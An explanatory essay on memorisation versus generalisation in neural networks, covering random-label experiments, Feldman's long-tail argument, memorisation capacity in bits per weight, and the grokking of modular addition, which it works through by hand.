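# Do neural networks learn principles or memorise patterns, and why are the last few percent of accuracy so hard to gain?

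## What it would mean for a network to learn a principle

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and run an automatic procedure that alters them until the program's answers fit a collection of examples. Networks built this way recognise objects in pictures, generate images and text, play board games and predict the shapes of proteins.

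A neural network may beat people at a hard task and then fail at one that people find easy. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, by the philosopher David Freeborn (2026), describes two opposite reactions to this. One is to ask how the network could do the hard task without some real grasp of the subject. The other is to ask how it could fail at the easy task if it had any grasp at all. Both reactions raise the question of whether training stores rules in the weights that carry over to new cases, or patterns from old ones. The answer matters most for the errors that remain once a network is mostly right, because one sound rule can fix thousands of cases at once, while a stored pattern helps only with cases close to the example it came from.

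### How engineers train a network

A phone app might use a neural network to decide whether a photograph shows a bird. The network receives the photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point, so a grey image 28 points wide and 28 high gives 784 numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights and adds up the products, and each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before. Between layers, the network applies a simple fixed operation, most commonly replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer produces a score, and a high score counts as "bird".

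With random weights, the scores are useless. To improve them, engineers need training data, here photographs that people have labelled. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the scores and the right labels into a single number, which is large when the answers are bad. If θ stands for all the weights together, f_θ(x) for the score on photograph x, and y for the right answer written as a number, one common loss is the average of (f_θ(x) − y)² over the training photographs. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The training program nudges all the weights that way, measures the loss again, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Nothing in the procedure refers to birds or to rules, so any weights that lower the loss will do.

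A low loss on the training photographs might therefore mean only that the network has stored them. To find out, engineers keep some labelled photographs, called the test set, out of training and test the network on them afterwards. The share it gets right is its accuracy.

### The basic terms, with the bird app

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. The app generalises if it recognises robins in photographs it was not trained on. Memorisation means getting a training example right only because that example was in the training data. Suppose the album holds one blurred photograph of a penguin. The app has memorised that photograph if it labels the penguin correctly but would have got it wrong without the photograph in its training data.

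Freeborn gives the contrast a mathematical form, taken from information theory. Let L(D) be the length of a plain listing of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis about them, and L(D | H) the length of what one must still write down once the hypothesis is given. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A network that stored every photograph separately would save no space, because its description of them would grow with each one added. But a rule such as "animals with feathers are birds" stays the same length however many photographs there are.

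That sentence about feathers is a transferable principle, a rule that gives right answers across a whole class of cases, including kinds absent from training. It covers ostriches even if the album has none. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Shortcuts also compress the data, so compression alone does not show that a network has learned a principle. If most of the birds in the album are against the sky, the network may learn "sky means bird". This is not memorisation, because the app will do well on unseen photographs from the same album, but it will go wrong on a hen in a kitchen.

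The hen is an out-of-distribution case, meaning it comes from a different mix of cases than the training data. More photographs from the same album would be in-distribution. Some of the labels may be wrong or ambiguous, such as a bat marked as a bird. This is called label noise.

The long tail consists of all the kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share. For example, if there are 1,000 unusual kinds of bird photograph, such as a penguin from behind or a heron in fog, and each makes up one photograph in 20,000, together they account for 5% of the photographs the app receives. An app that fails on all of them and on nothing else is 95% accurate. A test set of 1,000 photographs will contain about 50 of these rare cases, nearly all of different kinds, and most kinds will not appear in it at all. The engineers will learn that about one answer in twenty is wrong,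 but not what most of the failures look like.

From there, progress is measured in nines, each of which is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. On 1,000 photographs, 90% accuracy leaves 100 errors, 99% leaves 10 and 99.9% leaves one. If error follows a power law, falling as a fixed power of the amount of data, each nine multiplies the data needed by the same factor. Work on image recognition shows that this factor can be large. Accuracy differs from reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds across repeated runs, rewordings and changed conditions. If the app recognises a robin in one crop of a photograph but misses it in another, its reliability is poor, whatever its average accuracy.

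### Three questions that people run together

To say that a network "really learned" something can mean that it does well on new cases of the same kind, that it does well on new kinds of cases, or that it computes the answer by the rule a person would state. An ordinary test set measures only the first, and a network can do well on it by using a shortcut.

Even a tiny network can give correct answers without learning the rule behind them. Freeborn describes a 2018 experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a three-layer network to return whatever number it received, using a small set of even numbers. The network worked on nearby even numbers it had not seen but produced nonsense on odd numbers. It had not learned the rule, which applies equally to odd and even numbers.

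Freeborn's own experiment with a doughnut gave a more mixed result. He took the surface of a ring inside a box and used a short formula to assign every point in the box a number, which was zero on the surface, negative inside the dough and positive outside. He then trained a network with 4,481 weights on 262,144 points and their numbers, without giving it any information about rings or holes. When he traced the surface on which the trained network's output is zero, he got a single closed ring with exactly one hole. The network had captured a fact about the whole shape from separate points, but without using the formula. A network of this type approximates a curve by joining many flat pieces. Far outside the box it must fail, because along any straight line its output eventually changes at a constant rate, while the true value grows with the square of the distance.

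A more striking case is the network that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in 2023, which Freeborn analyses at length. Othello players place discs on a 64-square board and flip the opposing discs that they trap. The researchers gave the network only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and trained it to predict the next move. It predicted legal moves with very high accuracy in games held back from training, even when the researchers removed large parts of the tree of possible games from the training data.

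They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the first network's internal numbers. It got single squares wrong only about 2% of the time, but failed on a network with random weights. A probe shows only that the information is present, so the researchers also altered the internal numbers until the probe read a different board. The predicted moves changed to fit that new board, even when no legal game could have led to it. This is good evidence that the network keeps track of a board and uses it to predict moves. These tests don't show whether it works out the trapped discs by the rule in the rulebook.

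A network that uses the right rule should succeed on every kind of case the rule covers, so failure on a new kind is evidence that it does not use the rule. Success on a new kind does not prove that it does, because another method may also work on those cases.

It is also not obvious what counts as a new kind of input. Balestriero and colleagues showed in 2021 that when inputs are made of more than about a hundred numbers, almost every new one falls outside the region that the training examples enclose. By that measure, almost every new photograph of a robin is a new kind of input for the app. François Chollet had proposed a different measure in 2019. He argued that natural images fill only a thin, structured part of the space of possible images, and that the test should be whether a new case lies between old ones within that part. Freeborn accepts both descriptions and concludes that networks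 probably extend poorly beyond the structured part. The safest way to read an experiment is to check exactly what the experimenters withheld from training.

### Why a readable file is still a black box

Anyone with a copy of the doughnut network can print all 4,481 weights, but no single weight represents the hole, which exists only in what the weights do together. Researchers call networks black boxes because seeing the weights doesn't reveal why they produce a given answer. Language models, the networks that write text, are far harder to explain. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) attribute this to their size, with weights now numbering in the trillions, and to behaviours that do not appear in smaller models, so a full analysis of a small network may not carry over.

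In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace a wrong answer to a line of code and rewrite it. If the bird app rejects a penguin, however, the code that multiplies and adds is correct, and the same code and weights accept the robin. The engineers can fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, say 500 penguins. But this changes weights that other answers depend on, so they have to test again to see what else has changed.

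Researchers have identified and tested parts of some trained networks well enough to say what they compute. They call these parts circuits. The Othello work shows how much the choice of description can matter. The first probes needed a fairly complicated calculation to recover the board in terms of black and white. Neel Nanda later found that a much simpler one was enough to recover which discs were "mine" and which were "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move.

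### Who holds which view

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. Sutskever found this hard to reconcile with the same models' high scores on difficult tests.

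He suggested two explanations, both about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt adjusts the weights. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused. Or companies may, without quite meaning to, pick training tasks that resemble the public tests, so that scores rise faster than usefulness. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a student who does very well after 100 hours to have the better career.

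The two bugs are an anecdote about the models of 2025, and later models may well not behave this way. Sutskever's argument about learning is harder to dismiss. People might see and move well because evolution prepared them over hundreds of millions of years. But evolution cannot have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, and people still learn these from few examples. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and he thinks machines could have it too.

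Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, granted part of this when he spoke to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* in February 2026. Models train on trillions of words, more than any person hears, and he called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter, because earlier models began to generalise once their training data broadened. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, trained on a narrow body of literary text and did poorly on other kinds, he said. GPT-2 trained on a broad sweep of the internet and could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a task it hadn't been trained on. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of tasks widens. He also doubts that human learning is the right comparison, since a network starts from random weights and its training has to supply some of what evolution gave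 people. That reply is weakest on the skills Sutskever raised, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. Amodei also sells such models, though he has watched more of them being trained than almost anyone.

The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, written ten years after the first release of an experiment in which networks memorised random labels, makes a fuller case for optimism, with less at stake commercially. Its central argument is that shared rules tend to form first because a weight change that helps with many examples is reinforced by all of them, while one that helps with a single oddity is reinforced only by that example. Memorising the exceptions can then protect the rule. If training had to fit the penguin with the same features as the robin, it might spoil the answer for robins, and storing the penguin as an exception avoids that. The survey by Gan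 and colleagues reports that larger models memorise more, and the essay notes that they also generalise better in practice, so memorisation and generalisation can increase together.

The essay also concedes that when researchers change a well-known brainteaser so that the answer becomes trivial, language models often still give the original answer. The author hopes that such damage is confined to problems that sound like the famous one. That may be good enough for an average score, but it is less reassuring for someone who needs the last few nines of accuracy, because the long tail consists of local failures in places nobody has listed.

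Few of the people in this dispute changed their positions during 2026. Amodei told Patel that he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that scale and breadth of data matter more than clever methods. Marcus, in a lecture posted online in March and reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, called language models "deeply flawed imitators", much as he has argued for over two decades. In the same article, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects models to handle almost any intellectual task done on a computer within a couple of years, but still expects their abilities to stay "jagged". Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving, is closer to Sutskever's view. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he calls training a "fundamentally fragile process". In late August, Globes's *SSI could be set to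 unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described Sutskever as silent amid rumours that his company was about to release a model.

Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" falls between the camps. He argues that networks often learn real regularities, but as a patchwork of locally reliable pieces rather than a few principles that apply everywhere. In a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the rest, as a cannonball's flight supports Newton's account of the planets. A patchwork lacks this support, so an engineer who sees a network give correct answers about a thousand robins learns very little about how it will handle a penguin.

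## Networks that can memorise random labels and still generalise

The bird app could get every training photograph right by storing its label, without learning anything about birds. Researchers used to explain why good networks don't do this by saying they lack the capacity. A network too small or too constrained to store its examples one by one can fit them only by finding something they share. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training networks on random labels, which no rule could predict.

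### Random labels on ordinary photographs

The researchers used two standard collections of labelled images. CIFAR10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cat, dog and automobile. ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They trained several networks in the usual way, then trained them again from scratch after replacing every label with a random one, so that one cat might be labelled a ship and the next a frog. The random labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could fit them, but only by memorising the label of each image.

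Inception and AlexNet in the table are well-known network designs. All the figures come from runs without the usual measures against memorising.

| Network and images | True labels, training accuracy | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
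| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

With random labels, test accuracy necessarily fell to the level of guessing, but training accuracy hardly changed and training took only slightly longer. The networks even fitted images made of pure noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the CIFAR10 networks still fitted every label, learning whatever regularity remained and memorising the rest. Test accuracy declined steadily as the share of random labels grew.

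The old explanation also has a mathematical form, which the experiment undermines. Learning theory puts a ceiling on the gap between training error and test error, and the ceiling depends on how flexible the network is. One measure of flexibility, called Rademacher complexity, is

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

Here n is the number of images, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by coin toss, h(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, and the maximum is over all settings of the weights. E is the average over the coin tosses. If R is close to 0, the network cannot fit random labels, and its test error must be close to its training error. If the network can fit any random labels, R is close to 1, and the upper limit on the gap between the two errors is too high to rule out any test error. R does not depend on the images' labels, so it was the same in both runs of the small Inception and cannot explain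 why the network got 86% of test images right after one run and 10% after the other.

Another candidate was regularisation, meaning measures that discourage memorising, such as a penalty on large weights or random cropping of the images. Switching all of it off on ImageNet cut test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, which is still far above the 0.1% that guessing gives. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that large networks cannot in effect be much simpler than they look, because a simple class of models could not have fitted the random labels.

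Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to any n distinct inputs, where d is the count of numbers in each input. The proof places the inputs at different points along a line and puts one bend in the network's output just before each point. It then sets the slope after each bend, in order, so that the output matches the label at the next point. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, compared with the 1.65 million in the small Inception.

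None of this shows how much a network memorises when the labels are true. Even when the labels are random, a network can learn properties of the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that this sometimes helped networks when they were later trained on fresh images. In other conditions, training on random labels first made them do worse, because their later layers had become too specialised.

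### Why the best learner memorises rare cases

The experiment did not explain why networks would memorise at all on ordinary data, which has rules they could learn instead. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argued that they must memorise to be as accurate as possible, because ordinary data has a long tail of rare cases.

Suppose the bird app's album holds 1,000 photographs. Most show common kinds, which the app handles well. There are also 100 uncommon kinds, each making up one in 1,000 of the photographs that users send, and 1,000 freak kinds, each making up one in 100,000. Suppose too that the app correctly identifies a bird of these rarer kinds only if the album contains an example of that kind and the app has fitted the example's label.

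About 37 of the uncommon kinds and 10 of the freak kinds can be expected to appear in the album exactly once. The app cannot distinguish the uncommon kinds from the freaks among these 47 examples. If it memorises all of them, the uncommon kinds add 37 × 0.1 = 3.7 percentage points to its accuracy and the freaks add 0.01 points. The best policy is therefore to memorise everything, including ten labels that are almost useless.

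Memorising has a limit here too, because another 37 uncommon kinds and nearly all the freaks are missing from the album. They account for an error of about 4.7%, which the app cannot reduce by memorising the album more thoroughly.

Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation. In its simplest form,

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of lone examples the learner gets wrong),

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

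where α is the frequency of a kind and n the number of training examples. The ratio τ is the average frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once. In the album it is about 0.08 percentage points, and 47 times that gives the 3.7 points again. For a more realistic long tail, Feldman took 50,000 kinds whose frequencies fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and drew 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples were then the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, a learner that did not fit them would make about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, whose own error is about 15%.

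The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If the album's only bat is labelled "bird", the app has no other bat to check it against, so the given label is still the best guess. But if one of 300 robins has a wrong label, the other 299 show what it should be, and memorising the mistake may do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far some of the theoretical settings carry over to typical data.

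The theorem also assumes that the learner cannot work out the label of a rare kind from the other kinds. A transferable principle would break that assumption. An app that had learned "animals with feathers are birds" could recognise a heron as a bird without having memorised one. Memorising is necessary only for cases the network's rules don't cover, and the theorem does not establish how common those are in a real network.

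Feldman pointed to indirect evidence from some training methods that protect privacy. These methods ensure that no single example can have much effect on the finished network, which also prevents it from memorising individual labels. In 2017 Papernot and colleagues used such a method to reach 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without the protection. Privacy methods can also disturb training in other ways, so the lack of memorising may not account for the whole loss.

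### With and without a particular photograph

Feldman's measure of memorisation is the difference between how often a network labels a photograph correctly when trained with it and when trained without it. Training varies from run to run, so measuring this directly and reliably for each of 50,000 images would take millions of runs.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way that takes less computation. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and gave each network a random 70% of the training images. Each image was in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, so they could use the same 4,000 networks to compare the two groups for every image. They trained another 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

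About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more, meaning that training on the image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore helped test accuracy more than average ones did, even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures.

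If Feldman's theory is right, memorising a single training image should also help a network classify particular test images correctly. On ImageNet the researchers found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended that strongly on one training image. The share of test images affected was 8.9% on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples.

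They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the loss was on the paired test images, where accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 45.4%. So a few points of test accuracy, the kind that engineers work hardest to gain, came from individual stored examples.

Part of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the images. In the pairs with the strongest influence, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those showed similar scenes from different sources.

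The stored examples are also hard to isolate. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, just 38 images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already moved the unusual images close to others with the same label, so replacing the last layer would not remove the memorised examples.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a network do better on new combinations of their features.

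### How many bits a weight can hold

Storage and generalisation are harder to tell apart in language models. A model that completes a sum correctly may have stored that line of text, or it may be able to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *How much do language models memorize?* by first training models on text that contained no rules.

Each random text was a sequence of 64 tokens, the units in which a language model handles text, and each token was picked at random from 2,048. Identifying one item among 2,048 takes 11 yes-or-no answers, or 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model assigns each sequence a probability p, and a standard compression method can use the model to encode the sequence in −log₂ p bits. If a sequence takes only 4 bits to encode, the model must have memorised the other 700, because no random sequence helps to predict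 another.

The researchers trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The amount a network stored grew with the set until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per weight. One network with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Doubling the computer memory for each weight raised the average ceiling only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

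Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites that figure alongside an earlier estimate of about 2, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and got about 0.78. For adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished language model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives 2.00 bits per weight on a model with 1.5 billion weights, again as a lower bound.

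Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text with duplicates removed. A model could now save bits either by storing a passage or by learning how text in general works. To separate the two, they compared each model with a stronger reference model trained on far more text, and counted as memorised only what the smaller model predicted better than the reference. On small datasets, the models mostly memorised. Their predictions on new text got worse as the data approached the models' capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded it, while the amount memorised per passage fell. A possible reason is that a full network can lower its loss further only by using the same weights for many passages, and so must use what those passages share. The researchers call the point where the data exceeds capacity "grokking", a word that usually refers to delayed generalisation during a long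 training run.

On the largest datasets, the models could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages just as often, so the completions were due to generalisation. This agrees with a rough calculation. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or a two-thousandth of that text. The figure of 3.6 bits comes from networks of up to 20 million weights, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond them. The researchers checked a related formula, for how well one can tell whether a passage was in a model's training data, on networks of up to 1.5 billion weights, and most of its predictions came close. But the largest language models are far bigger, and their training data contain many passages more than once.

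Limited capacity can't fully explain generalisation, because the networks in the random-label experiment had plenty to spare. Fifty thousand labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, the small Inception could store almost eight times that, yet it still generalised when trained on the true labels. Running out of capacity may lead a language model to learn shared patterns, but image networks learn them even when they have capacity left.

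### Rules and exceptions in the same network

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a learner that has to apply a rule to new inputs and also recall every randomly labelled example. Each input is a list of random numbers. Most inputs get the label +1 or −1 from a fixed rule, the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers. The rest, a fraction ε called "facts", get their label from a coin toss. The learner does not know which labels are random.

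A learner that can only compute weighted sums cannot do both well. The more closely it follows the rule, the more facts it gets wrong. The researchers then considered kernel methods, which pass the input through a fixed set of curved functions and train only the weights that combine the results. The straight-line part of these functions, of strength μ₁, serves the rule, and the curved part, of strength μ⋆, stores the facts. For one common loss, the best balance is

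μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

With 10% facts, the ratio is about 1.03, so the two parts are nearly equal. At that balance, the learner recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any method of this type can. In one setting, it got 20.8% of new cases wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner.

With much more data, the error of these methods on the rule falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times the data, while the best possible learner needs only ten times as much. Learners that don't store the facts improve at the same rate as these methods, so storing the facts does not explain the slower rate. Whether any network can learn at the faster rate and still store the facts is an open question. The formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually reliable but is not a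 strict proof.

Farné and colleagues also trained real networks on 6,144 CIFAR10 images, in which cats and dogs kept their true labels and 1,228 automobiles got random ones. The four-layer network that did best on new cats and dogs still reproduced the label of every automobile. A two-layer network with random, untrained features got many of these labels wrong at the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs. Only automobiles had random labels, which may have made those labels easier to keep separate from the rule for cats and dogs than exceptions among the cats and dogs would have been.

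A network can also contain a rule that its answers do not show. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained small image networks with up to 100% of the labels redrawn at random. When they redrew 80% of the labels on handwritten digits, about 72% of all the labels were wrong, and the trained network got only 34% of new digits right. They then built a simple probe from the network's internal numbers. For each class, they took the training images with that label, right or wrong, and found the main directions in which these numbers varied. The probe assigned each new image to the class whose directions best matched the image's internal numbers. It got over 80% right, although it used the same bad labels as the network.

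Among the images labelled "seven", about 28% really were sevens, and each other digit made up only about 8%. A probe that summarises a whole class can use that surplus, whereas the network had to fit every wrong label separately. Leaving aside completely random labels, the probe beat the network in every combination tested except a larger network with 20% of its labels redrawn. The gain was sometimes modest. On a set of 200 classes with 80% of the labels redrawn, the probe was only 14% more accurate than the network, in relative terms.

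Two studies found that language models can also learn a rule while memorising wrong answers that break it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models trained on two artificial tasks, with a small share of the training answers wrong. One task required chaining two relations, such as finding the mother of someone's teacher. Even after memorising the wrong answers perfectly, the models still computed the right ones internally. Disturbing the internal states used for reasoning also damaged their recall of the wrong answers, so the models seem to use the rule even when recalling exceptions to it. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models trained on arithmetic could recover the rule internally with about 80% of the labels wrong, although fitting those labels stopped them from using the rule in their answers.

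A wrong answer therefore does not prove that a network lacks the rule. The two studies disagree about whether the rule or the memorised labels come first. In *Reason to Rote*, the models treated mislabelled examples much like correctly labelled ones early in training and memorised them later, as one would expect if shared rules form first. In the arithmetic study, the models often memorised wrong labels faster than right ones very early in training, possibly because that study used a much higher share of wrong labels. Even in that simple setting, tools that examine single neurons could not fully separate the rule from the memorised answers.

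## A small network that learns modular addition

When all the labels are correct and the task is small enough, researchers can read a learned rule directly from a network's weights. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours, it ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

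Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so the whole task fits in a table. A network that trains on some of these sums and gets the rest right must have found something they have in common.

### Right answers long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, and had about 400,000 weights each. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

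Their most striking run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 steps. For roughly the first 100,000 steps it showed almost no sign of generalising, and its loss on the other half rose for most of that time. Then its accuracy on that half began to climb, and it came close to 100% after about a million steps, long after most engineers would have stopped the run. The researchers named this delayed generalisation grokking.

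On x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), the networks only memorised their training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. But they did generalise on a mixed operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the addition table, about 3,830 sums, for training and kept the other 8,939 or so for testing. The network soon got every training sum right, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the others right.

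The network first looks up a list of 128 adjustable numbers for each input symbol. These start out random. After training, they encode cos(wa) and sin(wa) for each number a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. A cosine and a sine together give a point on a circle, so the network has in effect arranged its symbols around a clock face. With k = 1 they are in their usual order, and with k = 14 each number is 14 places further round than the one before.

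The network then combines the two inputs using the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Geometrically, this rotates the point for a by the angle of b. The products come partly from attention, the component of a transformer that controls how much each input symbol contributes to later layers.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score,

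cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the right answer.

The case of 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. With k = 1, each step round the circle is 360° / 7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities give

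cos(w(5+4)) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222,

sin(w(5+4)) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975.

That point is at 102.9°, two steps from zero, where the number 2 is. The first row of the table shows the scores for all seven candidates, and the next two rows show the results of the same calculation with k = 2 and k = 3.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
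|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With a single wave, the correct answer, 2, scores 1.00 and the next-highest score is 0.62. Adding the three waves lowers every wrong answer to −0.50. The larger network needs several waves even more. With a modulus of 113 and k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 on the wave with k = 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. The main network used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other networks of the same design, started from different random weights, used three or four waves each, mostly with other values of k.

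### How the researchers checked the method

Nanda and colleagues compared the formulas with the network's internal numbers to test whether the wave patterns in the weights were a by-product of some other calculation. The final weights, which turn internal numbers into scores, consisted of sines and cosines for the five values of k, apart from a remainder of under 0.55%. The functions cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained over 90% of the variation in the quantities that these weights pick out. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the scores.

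The stronger evidence comes from altering the network, as in the Othello experiment. Deleting any one of the five waves from the scores raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except those waves cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores, which the formula does not explain, was slightly harmful noise. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3%, and accuracy did not change.

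Knowing the five waves also let them track the method throughout training. They removed the waves from the scores on the training sums, to see how well the network did by memorising alone. They also kept only the waves, to see how well the general method did alone. Training fell into three phases:

- **Memorisation**, up to about pass 1,400. The network fits the training sums without using the five waves.
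- **Circuit formation**, from about 1,400 to 9,400. The general method grows and takes over more of the work on the training sums, but the loss on the test sums stays high.
- **Cleanup**, from about 9,400 to 14,000. The memorised answers fade and the test loss suddenly falls.

Test performance therefore jumps after the network has built the general method, when the stored answers stop masking it. The networks trained on wrong labels also contained a rule that their answers did not show, but they kept the memorised labels.

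### Why a penalty on large weights favours the general method

Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In simplified form, the training program minimises

loss on the training sums + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is right, the first term keeps falling as the right answer's lead over the others grows. That pushes the weights up, and the penalty pushes them down. A method that gets a large lead out of small weights does well on both terms.

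Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this gives the general method an advantage once there is enough data. A stored table needs more weight for each added sum, while the circle method already covers the new sum. Suppose the circle method needs 100 units of squared weight and a stored table needs 0.1 units per sum. (These numbers are invented, and the squared weight a real table needs may not rise in a straight line.) With 500 sums, the table needs 50 units, less than the circle method. With 3,830 sums, it needs 383, and the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the circle method and shrinking the table. The network still forms the table first because it learns the table faster. Why the general method takes longer to form is an open question.

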